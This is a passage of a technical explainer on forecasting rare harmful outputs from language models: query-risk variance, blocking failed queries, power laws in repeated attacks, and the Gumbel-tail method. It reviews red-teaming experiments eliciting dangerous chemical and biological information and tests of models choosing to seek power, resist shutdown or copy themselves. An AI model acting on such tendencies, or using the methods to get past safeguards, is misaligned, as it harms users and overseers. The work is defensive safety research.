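The factor in square brackets also widens the error when a tester repeats queries. With 10,000 templates used 100 times each, an average risk of 0.0001 and a share of one half, the expected number of harmful outputs is 100 and the standard deviation is about 71. For a million separate queries, the standard deviation would be 10.

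The formula applies both to identical texts and to templates that users complete with their own messages. The share is usually smaller for templates, because the users' messages create some variation within each one.

Even the correct standard deviation can give a poor idea of what will happen. Here are two ways to get the figures in the example:

- One template in 5,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail. The 10,000 templates include two risky ones on average, and each produces about 50 harmful outputs. There is a 14% chance that they include none, in which case the deployment produces no harmful output at all.
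- One template in 20,000 always fails, and the others each have a risk of one in 20,000. The count is about 50 with a probability of 61%, about 150 with a probability of 30%, and about 250 or more otherwise.

In both cases the average is 100, but a count near 100 is unlikely in the second. The aggregate risk also depends on the details. With a million fresh queries, at least one harmful output would be practically certain, but in the first case the probability is only 86%. For T templates, the general formula is

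1 − (E[(1−p)ᵐ])ᵀ

which treats the m uses of a template as retries and the templates themselves as fresh draws.

Some real templates are used more than others, and the most popular ones can account for most of the variance. Suppose one template accounts for 100,000 of the million runs and the other 900,000 runs each use a different text. With the same average risk and share, the expected count is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 707. If the risks are distributed as in the second case above, most of the variance comes from a one in 20,000 chance that the popular template always fails and produces 100,000 harmful outputs. Developers can greatly reduce this uncertainty by testing each of their most heavily used templates many times.

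### Blocking queries that have already failed

Suppose a developer runs every query once and blocks the ones that fail. A query survives with probability 1−p, so the average risk of the surviving queries is

E[p(1−p)] / (1−μ) = μ × (1 − share)

Blocking therefore cuts the average risk by a fraction equal to the between-query share. The average stays at 1% in model A, falls to 0.5% in model C, and falls to zero in model B.

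Testing each query more times before deciding whether to block it helps in C but not in A. If the developer runs each query ten times and blocks any that fail at least once, they block 2.9% of C's queries, and the rest have an average risk of about 0.09%. In A, they block 9.6% of the queries, and the rest are exactly as risky as before. After 100 runs per query, they would have blocked 63% of A's queries without making the rest any safer.

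These figures apply only if the same queries are repeated. When every query in deployment is new, a list of blocked texts catches nothing, even for model B. The developer then needs a filter that detects features the failing queries share, if any. Simple rewording can also get a query past a list of exact texts.

Templates are a better target for blocking because they recur. In the first of the two template examples, switching off each template after its first harmful output would reduce the expected total from 100 to about two. If every template had the same risk of one in 10,000, the same policy would reduce it only to about 99.5.

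### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

For a single query, the chance of no failure in K runs is (1−p)ᴷ, which shrinks exponentially. With a risk of 50%, it is about 0.1% after ten runs and about one in a million after 20. But when researchers give models a set of tasks, the share of tasks still unsolved often shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share by about the same number.

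*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that differences between tasks can explain this. After K attempts, almost all tasks with a success probability well above 1/K have been solved, while most tasks with a probability well below 1/K have not. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of tasks whose probability is below about 1/K. That share declines slowly as K increases if enough tasks have very small probabilities.

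To make this precise, suppose that near zero the density of p is approximately C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For large K, (1−p)ᴷ is close to e^(−Kp) at the small values of p that matter, so the unsolved share is approximately

∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−Kp) dp = C Γ(b) K^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which here is just a constant. The unsolved share thus follows a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law at large K implies a density of this form near zero. They state both results for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the unsolved share once that share is small.

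For instance, if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after K attempts is 1/(K+1), which is 10% after nine attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If they are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 instead, only about three tasks in ten million remain unsolved after 99 attempts. The slow decline in the first case comes entirely from tasks with very small probabilities.

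Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on published records of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, which made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average across problems followed a power law with an exponent between 0.19 and 0.37, depending on the model. For the largest model, the fitted curve gives about 1.6% of problems solved with one attempt, 47% with 100 and 87% with 10,000. If every problem had a 1.6% chance of success per attempt, the model would solve 81% with 100 attempts and nearly all with 1,000. Most models showed the same pattern in data on repeated attempts to get past safeguards. The exception was a model whose safeguards failed on every prompt within the allowed attempts, so it lacked the tail of tiny probabilities that produces a power law.

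The same reasoning applies to harmful outputs, with per-query risk in place of the chance of success. When Angell and colleagues ran harmful requests up to 10,000 times, the share that had produced a harmful output at least once kept rising steadily, as it would if the requests had a wide range of small risks. Model C also follows a power law, but its exponent is only 0.01, so 93% of its queries haven't produced a harmful output after 1,000 runs. If some queries have no risk at all, the share without a harmful output levels off above zero.

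Users' queries may not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why one may appear in benchmarks, neither of which applies to ordinary use: benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and researchers are more likely to pursue a striking pattern.

Even where a power law holds, extending a straight line from a small test can give bad forecasts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the line may not reach its final slope until K is large. The points used to fit it also come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. In their tests, extrapolated lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

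Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task, then use it to calculate the expected success rate after K attempts. They also concentrate new attempts on the tasks with the fewest successes so far, because small probabilities determine what happens at large K. On three datasets, their predictions were closer to the results of 10,000 attempts per task than the older methods' predictions were.

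The method assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, so it doesn't cover users who change their approach after a refusal. It also assumes that a beta distribution fits the per-query risks. If it doesn't, more data won't correct the forecast. A beta distribution never gives a group of queries a risk of exactly zero, so it can't describe the model that fails half the time on 2% of queries and never on the rest. With only two runs per query, a tester could easily mistake that model for C and predict that 7.2% of queries would fail within 1,000 runs, when the true figure is 2%.

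## Forecasting the riskiest queries from a small evaluation set

The average risk is enough to forecast harm from fresh queries, but it is a poor guide to how risky the worst query is. The worst query matters because people can repeat it. An attacker who finds a query that produces harmful output half the time can resend it or post it online, and a company may unknowingly put a risky system prompt before every customer's message.

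Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting two quantities. Worst-query risk is the largest per-query risk among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose per-query risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. A tester who has measured the risk of 1,000 queries might want to forecast the worst-query risk among 100,000 similar ones. The highest risk among the 1,000 has a 99% chance of being too low an estimate, because the other set is 100 times as large.

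### The Gumbel-tail method

The procedure, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, has six steps. All its logarithms are natural ones.

1. Estimate the per-query risk p of each of the m evaluation queries.
2. Convert each risk to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Riskier queries have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, meaning the share of all queries that score higher.
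4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by ordinary least squares.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and read off the score Q.
6. Convert Q back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Jones and colleagues don't state how they estimate S in the third step. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) finds that their first figure matches a standard rule that gives the i-th highest of m scores a survival probability of i/(m+1).

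The fifth step takes a line of algebra. At S = 1/n the line gives log(1/n) = aQ + b, and log(1/n) is −log n, so

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The original paper mistakenly prints log n − b instead of log n + b. Using the printed equation will produce badly wrong forecasts. In the example below, it gives a forecast of 99% instead of 13%.

### A worked example

Suppose that among 1,000 evaluation queries the riskiest has p = 0.01 and the tenth riskiest has p = 0.001. For simplicity, let their survival probabilities be 1/1,000 and 10/1,000. A real forecast would use the ten highest scores, but two points are enough to draw a line.

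| Query | p | −log p | ψ | log S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 0.01 | 4.605 | −1.527 | −6.908 |
| Tenth riskiest | 0.001 | 6.908 | −1.933 | −4.605 |

The slope a is −2.303/0.405, or about −5.68, and b is about −15.58. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68), or about −0.72. Converting back gives a risk of about 0.13.

A quicker method gives the same result. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to ψ and therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here −log p falls from 6.908 for the one-in-100 query to 4.605 for the one-in-1,000 query, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds.

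| Number of queries | −log p | Forecast of the worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The double logarithm keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%. If the tester extended a line through log p instead, the forecast risk would rise tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, reaching 100% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 1,000% at a million.

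The forecast is that, on average, one query in 100,000 has a risk above 0.13. The highest risk varies from one set of 100,000 queries to another, and there is a 37% chance that no query in a given set exceeds 0.13. If the line were exactly right, the highest risk would fall between 0.08 and 0.30 in nine sets out of ten.

To forecast behaviour frequency, the tester starts from a risk and uses the same line to find what fraction of queries exceed it. In the example, about one query in 51,000 has a risk above 10%, so a set of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of containing at least one. Only about one query in 47 million has a risk above 50%.

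The line also helps forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output in a deployment. Jones and colleagues simulate deployments by taking ordinary risks from the evaluation set and the rarest ones from the line. In the example, about 100 of the 100,000 deployment queries would be riskier than anything in the evaluation set. Those 100 would produce about 2.5 harmful outputs on average, and the next 900 riskiest would produce about 2.5 more. The aggregate risk is therefore above 99%, although the riskiest query would probably produce a harmless output.

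The method works only if risk varies gradually from query to query. In model B, every risk is 0 or 1, so every score is infinite and there is no line to fit. If the evaluation set contains none of the failing queries, you can't tell from the others that such queries exist.

### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Suppose we repeatedly draw large samples from the same distribution and record the maximum of each. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the samples grow, that shape must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family.

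For a Gumbel distribution with location c and scale β, the survival probability is

S = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − c)/β))

At high scores the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny, S is approximately exp(−(ψ − c)/β), and so

log S ≈ −ψ/β + c/β

This is a straight line with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = c/β.

The theorem does not determine which of the three families applies to a given model and set of queries. Jones and colleagues choose Gumbel by analogy with how language models improve during training. A model's average loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct text, and it falls roughly as a power of the computation used. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of search, so −log p for the riskiest query might fall as a power of the number of queries, as a straight line in ψ implies. The analogy makes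 the Gumbel form plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for it depends on how well the line fits measured risks.

The choice of family can change a forecast a great deal. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the general formula that covers all three. Among the values above a high threshold, the share that exceed it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

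where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail (Fréchet), a negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit (Weibull), and ξ = 0 gives the straight line in log S. The Gumbel-tail method fixes ξ at 0. In the worked example, keeping the riskiest query and the slope at that point the same, a ξ of 0.3 would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 13% to 45%, and a ξ of −0.3 would lower it to 5%. Estimating ξ from the data wouldn't settle the matter, because with ten points its standard error is about 0.3.

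Even for a distribution in the Gumbel family, the log survival curve may not be straight over the range a forecast has to cover. Schwarzer and Niekum give the normal distribution as an example. Its maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, but its log survival curve keeps bending. If the scores in the worked example were normally distributed and passed through the same two points, the one-in-100,000 risk would be 8% instead of 13%, and the one-in-a-billion risk would be 37% instead of 67%.

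### Tests on requests for dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual tendency to refuse wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They discarded any query that contained a key word from the answer, then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

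For most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the answer. A single pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the sentence, so the tester doesn't have to sample any runs. But p leaves out harmful answers that are worded differently, so it can be far below the total probability of a harmful answer. The approach is also harder to apply to newer models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the sentence then depends on reasoning that differs from run to run.

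The researchers randomly split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared each forecast with the highest p in the corresponding deployment set. Forecasts for the largest deployment sets had the fewest tests, because 100,000 queries are enough for nine separate tests with 1,000 evaluation and 10,000 deployment queries each, but for only one test with 90,000 deployment queries.

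For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the evaluation queries instead of fitting a line to the top ten scores. They measured accuracy mainly by log error, the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value. A log error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

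| Result | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: mean log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk: forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency: mean log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk: mean log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The behaviour-frequency forecasts used a different p, the probability that the model produces a key word after being given the words before it in the fixed sentence. These probabilities are higher, but they apply to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer. The researchers tried thresholds from 10% to 90% and made forecasts only when queries above the threshold were too rare to expect even one in the evaluation set.

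The log-normal method did much worse on behaviour frequency than on worst-query risk because risk rises slowly with the number of queries. In the worked example, a tenfold increase in queries, from 100,000 to a million, only doubles the forecast risk, from 13% to 26%. A method that underestimates the risk by a factor of two can therefore underestimate how common risky queries are by a factor of ten.

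The aggregate-risk forecasts in the table used 1,000 evaluation queries and covered deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries. For deployments above 100,000, the researchers had to reuse queries, which slightly lowers the aggregate risk because repeats can't add any query rarer than those in the original 100,000.

These results apply when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which the random split guarantees. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. A developer might reduce this problem by drawing the evaluation set from past usage or a small beta test.

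### What a log error of 1.7 means

A mean log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. If a forecast with that error gives a worst-query risk of one in a million, the true risk is about one in 20,000 or one in 50 million. The paper also reports that 72% of forecasts in the same tests were within one order of magnitude of the actual risk, which may seem hard to reconcile with so large a mean error.

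Both figures can be true if the remaining 28% of forecasts missed by a long way. Even if every forecast in the 72% had a log error of just under 1, the others would need to average about 3.4 for the mean to be 1.7. If the 72% were perfect, the others would need to average about 6. The forecasts outside one order of magnitude were therefore wrong by a typical factor of between 2,500 and a million. A developer who relies on a single forecast has roughly a one in four chance of getting one of these.

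The paper's introduction reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude, compared with 72% across the whole experiment. Jones and colleagues repeat the 86% in their summary on Anthropic's website but don't mention the 72%. The paper's detailed results don't include an evaluation set of 900, but for the closest combination, 1,000 queries to 90,000, the mean log error was 1.2, which is also better than the overall 1.7.

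A forecast can also have a large log error but a small absolute error. The average absolute error was below 0.02 in every setting because the probability of one exact sentence is usually very low. Misestimating a one-in-a-billion risk by a factor of 100 barely changes the absolute error.

Converting ψ back to p makes forecasts of very small risks especially unreliable. If the forecast score is too low by 0.1, the forecast of −log p is too high by about 10%. That error turns a true risk of 10% into a forecast of about 8%, which is close enough for most purposes, but it makes the forecast for a true risk of 10⁻²⁰ about 130 times too low. The fixed-sentence tests may therefore make the method look less accurate than it would be for the larger risks that a developer most needs to know about.

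### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

Jones and colleagues remark that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time, so underestimating 34% of the time suggests a tendency to overestimate. The tendency is stronger than that comparison implies. The forecast is the level of risk exceeded by one query in n, and a set of n queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one above it. Even a tester who knew the distribution of risks perfectly would therefore underestimate the worst-query risk 63% of the time with this forecast.

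Schwarzer and Niekum traced the tendency to the way the method fits its line. The i/(m+1) rule overstates how common the highest evaluation scores typically are, especially the score of the riskiest query. This raises the line and makes it climb too fast. The direction of the regression adds to the problem, because Jones and colleagues fit log S to the scores and then solve for the score. This gives higher forecasts than fitting the scores to log S, unless the ten points lie exactly on a line.

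Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the combined effect for a tail that is in fact straight. With ten points and a deployment set 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the expected top score among 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment contains. In the worked example, the expected top score among 100,000 queries corresponds to a risk of about 16%, while the average forecast would be about 24%.

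An earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, called over-prediction the "safety-favorable direction". The later version adds that over-prediction isn't a dependable safety margin, because its size varies with the number of points, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can correct the bias first and then add one. Schwarzer and Niekum give formulas that remove the bias exactly for a straight tail.

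### Measuring risk by repeated runs

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues came closer to measuring the risk of any harmful answer. They ran each of 10,000 queries 100 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 times when fewer than ten queries had produced a failure. For each query, they measured the share of outputs that contained a key word. They kept only the substances for which no query in a first sample of 100 had a measured risk above 50%. The deployment sets held 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

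The forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean log error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest risk in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. The mean absolute error is 0.12 in the paper's appendix but 0.172 in its main text. When the highest risk was below 50% in the evaluation set but above 50% in deployment, the method forecast a risk above 50% three times out of four.

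These results are much better than those for the fixed sentences, but the forecasts were shorter and the risks larger. Checking for a key word is also a crude way to grade outputs, since an output can contain the word without giving useful instructions.

Estimating risk from repeated runs introduces another difficulty, because chance tends to inflate the highest estimates. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 of model A's queries 100 times each. Each query's true risk is 1%, but the highest observed rate will usually be 5% or 6%. If three of the top ten queries have observed rates of 5% and the other seven have 4%, the fitted line forecasts a risk of more than 10% for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

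Checking that forecast with the same kind of measurement wouldn't reveal the error. Among 100,000 of model A's queries with 100 runs each, the highest observed rate would be about 7% or 8%, so the forecast would seem fairly accurate even though the true worst-query risk is 1%. This matters less for the largest risks in the Haiku experiment, because 100 runs measure a risk of 50% to within about 5 percentage points. When the top estimates are only a few failures in 100, the tester should rerun those queries and estimate their risks from the new runs alone.

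The main practical obstacle is the compute needed for all these runs. Only the ten highest scores affect the line, so Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that clearly won't score that high. They also mention importance sampling, and Parulekar and Liu propose using their own rare-event estimates as inputs to the forecast.

### Misaligned actions and the choice of attacker

Jones and colleagues also forecast how a model would behave under different system prompts when nobody is trying to misuse it. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, varying in tone and level of detail, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Here, p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option. For each of the 107 questions,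 they forecast the highest p that any system prompt in the deployment set would produce.

The Gumbel-tail method's mean absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. These averages include questions on which at least one evaluation prompt had already raised the probability of the misaligned option above 50%, so the developer would know about the problem without a forecast. On the other questions, the Gumbel-tail method's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score.

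The Gumbel-tail method was far better than the log-normal method at forecasting how many system prompts would make the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned option. Its mean log error was about 1 (a factor of 11), compared with 4.1 (a factor of more than 12,000) for the log-normal method. The researchers caution that answers to a small set of artificial questions may not match what a model does in open-ended tasks.

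Another experiment used the forecasts to plan a search for harmful queries. With a fixed budget, a tester can have either a cheap model write many attack queries or an expensive model write fewer. The forecasts correctly identified which choice would produce the riskiest query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two choices differed in risk by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

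All the tested models date from 2024. No worst-query forecast covered more than 90,000 queries, because checking a forecast requires measuring every query in the deployment set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and their longest tests spanned about three.

### Later tests on other models

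Angell and colleagues repeated the idea with a better measure of risk, their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful output. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests from their experiment on wording in the evaluation set and the rest in the deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, then

P(worst-query risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Using the evaluation set to estimate F, they found that this formula accurately predicted the chance of exceeding various thresholds in the deployment set.

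The test was easier than a real forecast because the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set, and random splitting put rewordings of the same request in both. The formula needs a fitted tail to forecast risks above those in the evaluation set. If F is the observed share, it equals 1 for any τ above the highest evaluation risk, so the formula gives a probability of zero.

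Schwarzer and Niekum ran a harder test of the original method on 11 open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Risk was the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They fitted the line to the top ten of 44 prompts and repeated each test with 200 random draws.

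For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At each model's least favorable deployment size, the actual worst-query risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. The evaluation set had only 44 prompts, so the top ten make up nearly a quarter of it, and the line may describe fairly ordinary prompts better than extreme ones.

The direction of the error depends on what the tester measures. In another test on WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts with five different scores, including reply length, toxicity and a similar score for offensive language. The average forecast was too high for four of the five. The researchers suggest that three of those scores have an upper limit, which the forecast line exceeds.

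Forecasts are too low when the tail is heavier than the line assumes or when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. In the second case, fitting the line differently won't help if the evaluation scores carry no information about the missing kind. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part, forecast the second from the first, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. The main version of the training uses only adjustments that would lower a query's risk, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming riskier.

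One experiment tested this on a game in which a 600-million-parameter model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the queries were attacks optimized against the model, so an evaluation set of 44 queries usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold and made the most successful attack far less likely to work.

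Training against a risk score could also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The score in this game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 full replies from a version with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the trained model revealed it in none.

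Real prompts were harder. In the first runs on WildChat, training ruined the models, and most of the replies the researchers examined consisted of asterisks. With a gentler version, which limits how far training can move the risk scores, the model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 3.

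## How much a forecast depends on the evaluation set

The Gumbel-tail method fits its line to the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation set, so one unusual query can change the forecast a lot. In the worked example, the tenth riskiest of 1,000 queries had a risk of 0.001 and the riskiest had 0.01. The table below varies only the riskiest query's risk and uses a line through those two points.

| Risk of the riskiest of 1,000 queries | Forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 |
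|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.03 | 0.41 |

A tenfold difference in one query's risk changes the forecast 25-fold. Luck could easily produce much of this range. If the line in the example were exactly right, the riskiest of 1,000 queries would have a risk above 0.03 in about one in five evaluation sets, and below 0.003 in about one in forty.

The difference grows because the forecast extends the line two tenfold steps beyond the evaluation set, and each step adds the gap between the highest and tenth-highest scores. Raising the highest score by 0.1 therefore raises the forecast score by 0.3.

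The riskiest query has less influence when the line is fitted to ten points instead of two. When the ten points lie close to a line, raising the top score by 0.1 raises the forecast score by about 0.2. Suppose the other nine queries stay on the example's line and the riskiest rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The ten-point forecast then rises from 0.13 to 0.36, while the two-point forecast rises to 0.41. If the riskiest instead falls to 0.006, just above the second riskiest, the ten-point forecast is 0.09 and the two-point forecast is 0.06.

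The extra points help much less when one query is far riskier than the rest. If the other nine lie on the line from the table's first row and the riskiest has a risk of 0.03, the ten-point forecast is 0.44, slightly higher than the two-point one. The method fits a line for log S as a function of the scores, and a single very high score makes that line flatter, so the forecast risk rises faster as the number of queries grows.

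Schwarzer and Niekum give the most precise unbiased forecast that the top ten scores allow when the tail is exactly straight. It is approximately

forecast score = z + s × [log(n/m) + 2.83]

where z is the tenth-highest score, s is the average amount by which the nine higher scores exceed it, and 2.83 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9. The standard error is about a third of the distance from z to the forecast. In the worked example, a typical forecast would be about 16%, and one standard error either way covers 6% to 30%. A developer with a perfectly straight tail and the best unbiased formula would still have this much uncertainty.

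### One evaluation set or many

Jones and colleagues measured how much of the error in forecasts of behaviour frequency comes from the choice of evaluation set. For each of their 19 questions about dangerous substances, they drew 1,000 random evaluation sets from a pool of about 100,000 queries. They scored each forecast separately, then averaged the forecasts made under the same settings and scored the average. They did much the same for the other two tests in the table. The table gives mean log errors.

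| Test | Forecasts from single sets | Forecasts averaged over many sets |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, calculated probabilities | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Dangerous information, repeated runs | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Misaligned actions | 1.05 | 0.54 |

In the first test, averaging reduces the typical error from a factor of about 6 to a factor of about 2.4. Some sets give forecasts that are too high and others too low, and averaging removes this random error. It can't remove a bias that affects every set, such as one caused by a curved tail or a line that climbs too fast. As a rough guide, if the averaged forecast were always off by 0.38 orders of magnitude and single forecasts were normally distributed around it, their standard deviation would need to be about 0.9, or a factor of 8, to produce a mean error of 0.80.

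The figures for misaligned actions are harder to interpret. For the log-normal method, the mean log error rose from 4.10 for single forecasts to 5.39 for averaged ones. That would be impossible if each setting had the same weight in both figures, because an average of several forecasts can't be further from the truth than the forecasts are on average. The researchers used only evaluation sets in which no system prompt had a risk above 50%, so there were probably more sets for some questions than for others. A different mix of questions may therefore explain part of the fall from 1.05 to 0.54.

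A developer with one evaluation set can't benefit from averaging. At the largest set size, 1,000 sets of 1,000 queries would include nearly every query in the pool, so the averaged forecast used about 100 times as much data as a single set. Redrawing sets from the same 1,000 queries adds no data. If the riskiest query happens to have a risk of 0.03 instead of 0.01, most of the redrawn sets will include it, and none will include queries missing from the original set. The average of their forecasts will therefore keep most of the random error from the original draw.

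### Larger evaluation sets

Collecting more queries makes the forecasts more accurate. This table gives the mean log error for worst-query risk in Jones and colleagues' tests, averaged over nine deployment sizes.

| Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's typical error from a factor of about 105 to about 22. The log-normal method hardly improved, which suggests that most of its error comes from assuming the wrong shape for the distribution.

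A larger evaluation set shortens the extrapolation, which explains only part of the improvement. When the deployment set was about 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the error was 2.15 with 100 evaluation queries, 1.84 with 200, 1.71 with 500 and 1.21 with 1,000. If the tail were exactly straight, the typical error in the score would be about the same in all four cases. Jones and colleagues conjecture that larger sets reach further into the extreme tail, where the straight line should fit better. Larger sets also contain riskier queries, and a given error in the score produces a smaller log error when the risk is higher. The figures for 500 and 1,000 queries are less certain because each comes from only one test per question and model.

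The forecast error for behavior frequency fell only from 0.84 to 0.76 as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. However, forecasting from the larger sets was harder, because the researchers made forecasts only for behaviors too rare to expect even once in the evaluation set.

### Testing for the luck of the draw

A forecast from one evaluation set can be wrong because of which queries the tester drew, noise in each estimated risk, or a tail that is not yet straight at the levels the set reaches. These three sources of error need separate tests.

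To test for the first, a tester with 1,000 queries can pick 100 at random, forecast the highest risk among the other 900, and compare the forecast with the measured value. The 900 queries allow several checks because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the j-th highest of N scores is about as rare as the highest of N/j. The tester can therefore compare the second-highest score with a forecast for 450 queries, and the third-highest with a forecast for 300.

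Repeating this with many random splits gives a typical error, but for a forecast covering nine times as many queries as the evaluation set, instead of 100 times as many. The splits are also far from independent. The riskiest query will be among the 900 being forecast in nine splits out of ten, so if its risk is unusually high, those splits will make the forecast look too low.

Splitting also can't reveal a kind of query that the whole set lacks. If a kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that m evaluation queries miss it and n deployment queries include it is

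(1−ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]

If one query in 10,000 is of a certain kind, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 evaluation queries will include none of that kind and 100,000 deployment queries will include at least one. The tester would need about 30,000 evaluation queries for a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Queries that look risky by chance

The highest estimates from a limited number of runs tend to be too high, even when some queries are riskier than the rest. Suppose 990 of 1,000 queries have a risk of 1% and the other ten have a risk of 3%. If the tester runs each query 100 times, about five queries will fail at least five times, and about two thirds of those will be 1% queries that failed unusually often by chance. The observed rate for this group will average about 5.4%, while its true risk will average about 1.7%.

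Fresh runs correct these estimates, but some risky queries will, by chance, have too few failures in the first round to be selected for rerunning. Rerunning the hundred queries with the most failures would include only about six of the ten with a 3% risk. The tester should therefore rerun many more queries than are needed to fit the line and, if possible, use more runs in the first round.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the risk of 25 rewordings of each harmful request, then picked the riskiest. To check the estimates, they ran the chosen rewordings on the original models without importance sampling. They did this 100 times for each of 100 requests and counted how many requests produced at least one harmful output.

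| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

If the high estimates had been only luck, the chosen rewordings would have failed about as often as any other rewording. But the researchers compared them with the original wording, so part of the gap could be because Grok-3's rewordings are riskier in general. A randomly chosen rewording of each request would have been a better comparison.

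Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a fixed text directly in their main tests on dangerous substances, so the errors of 0.80 and 0.38 contain no noise from repeated runs.

### Changing the number of points

To check whether the tail is straight, a tester can refit the line with different numbers of points. Using more points reduces the random error. In the worked example, the best unbiased forecast from the top fifty scores would have a one-standard-error range of 10% to 23%, compared with 6% to 30% for the top ten. But the narrower range assumes that the tail is straight down to the fiftieth query, which has a risk of only about one in 10,000.

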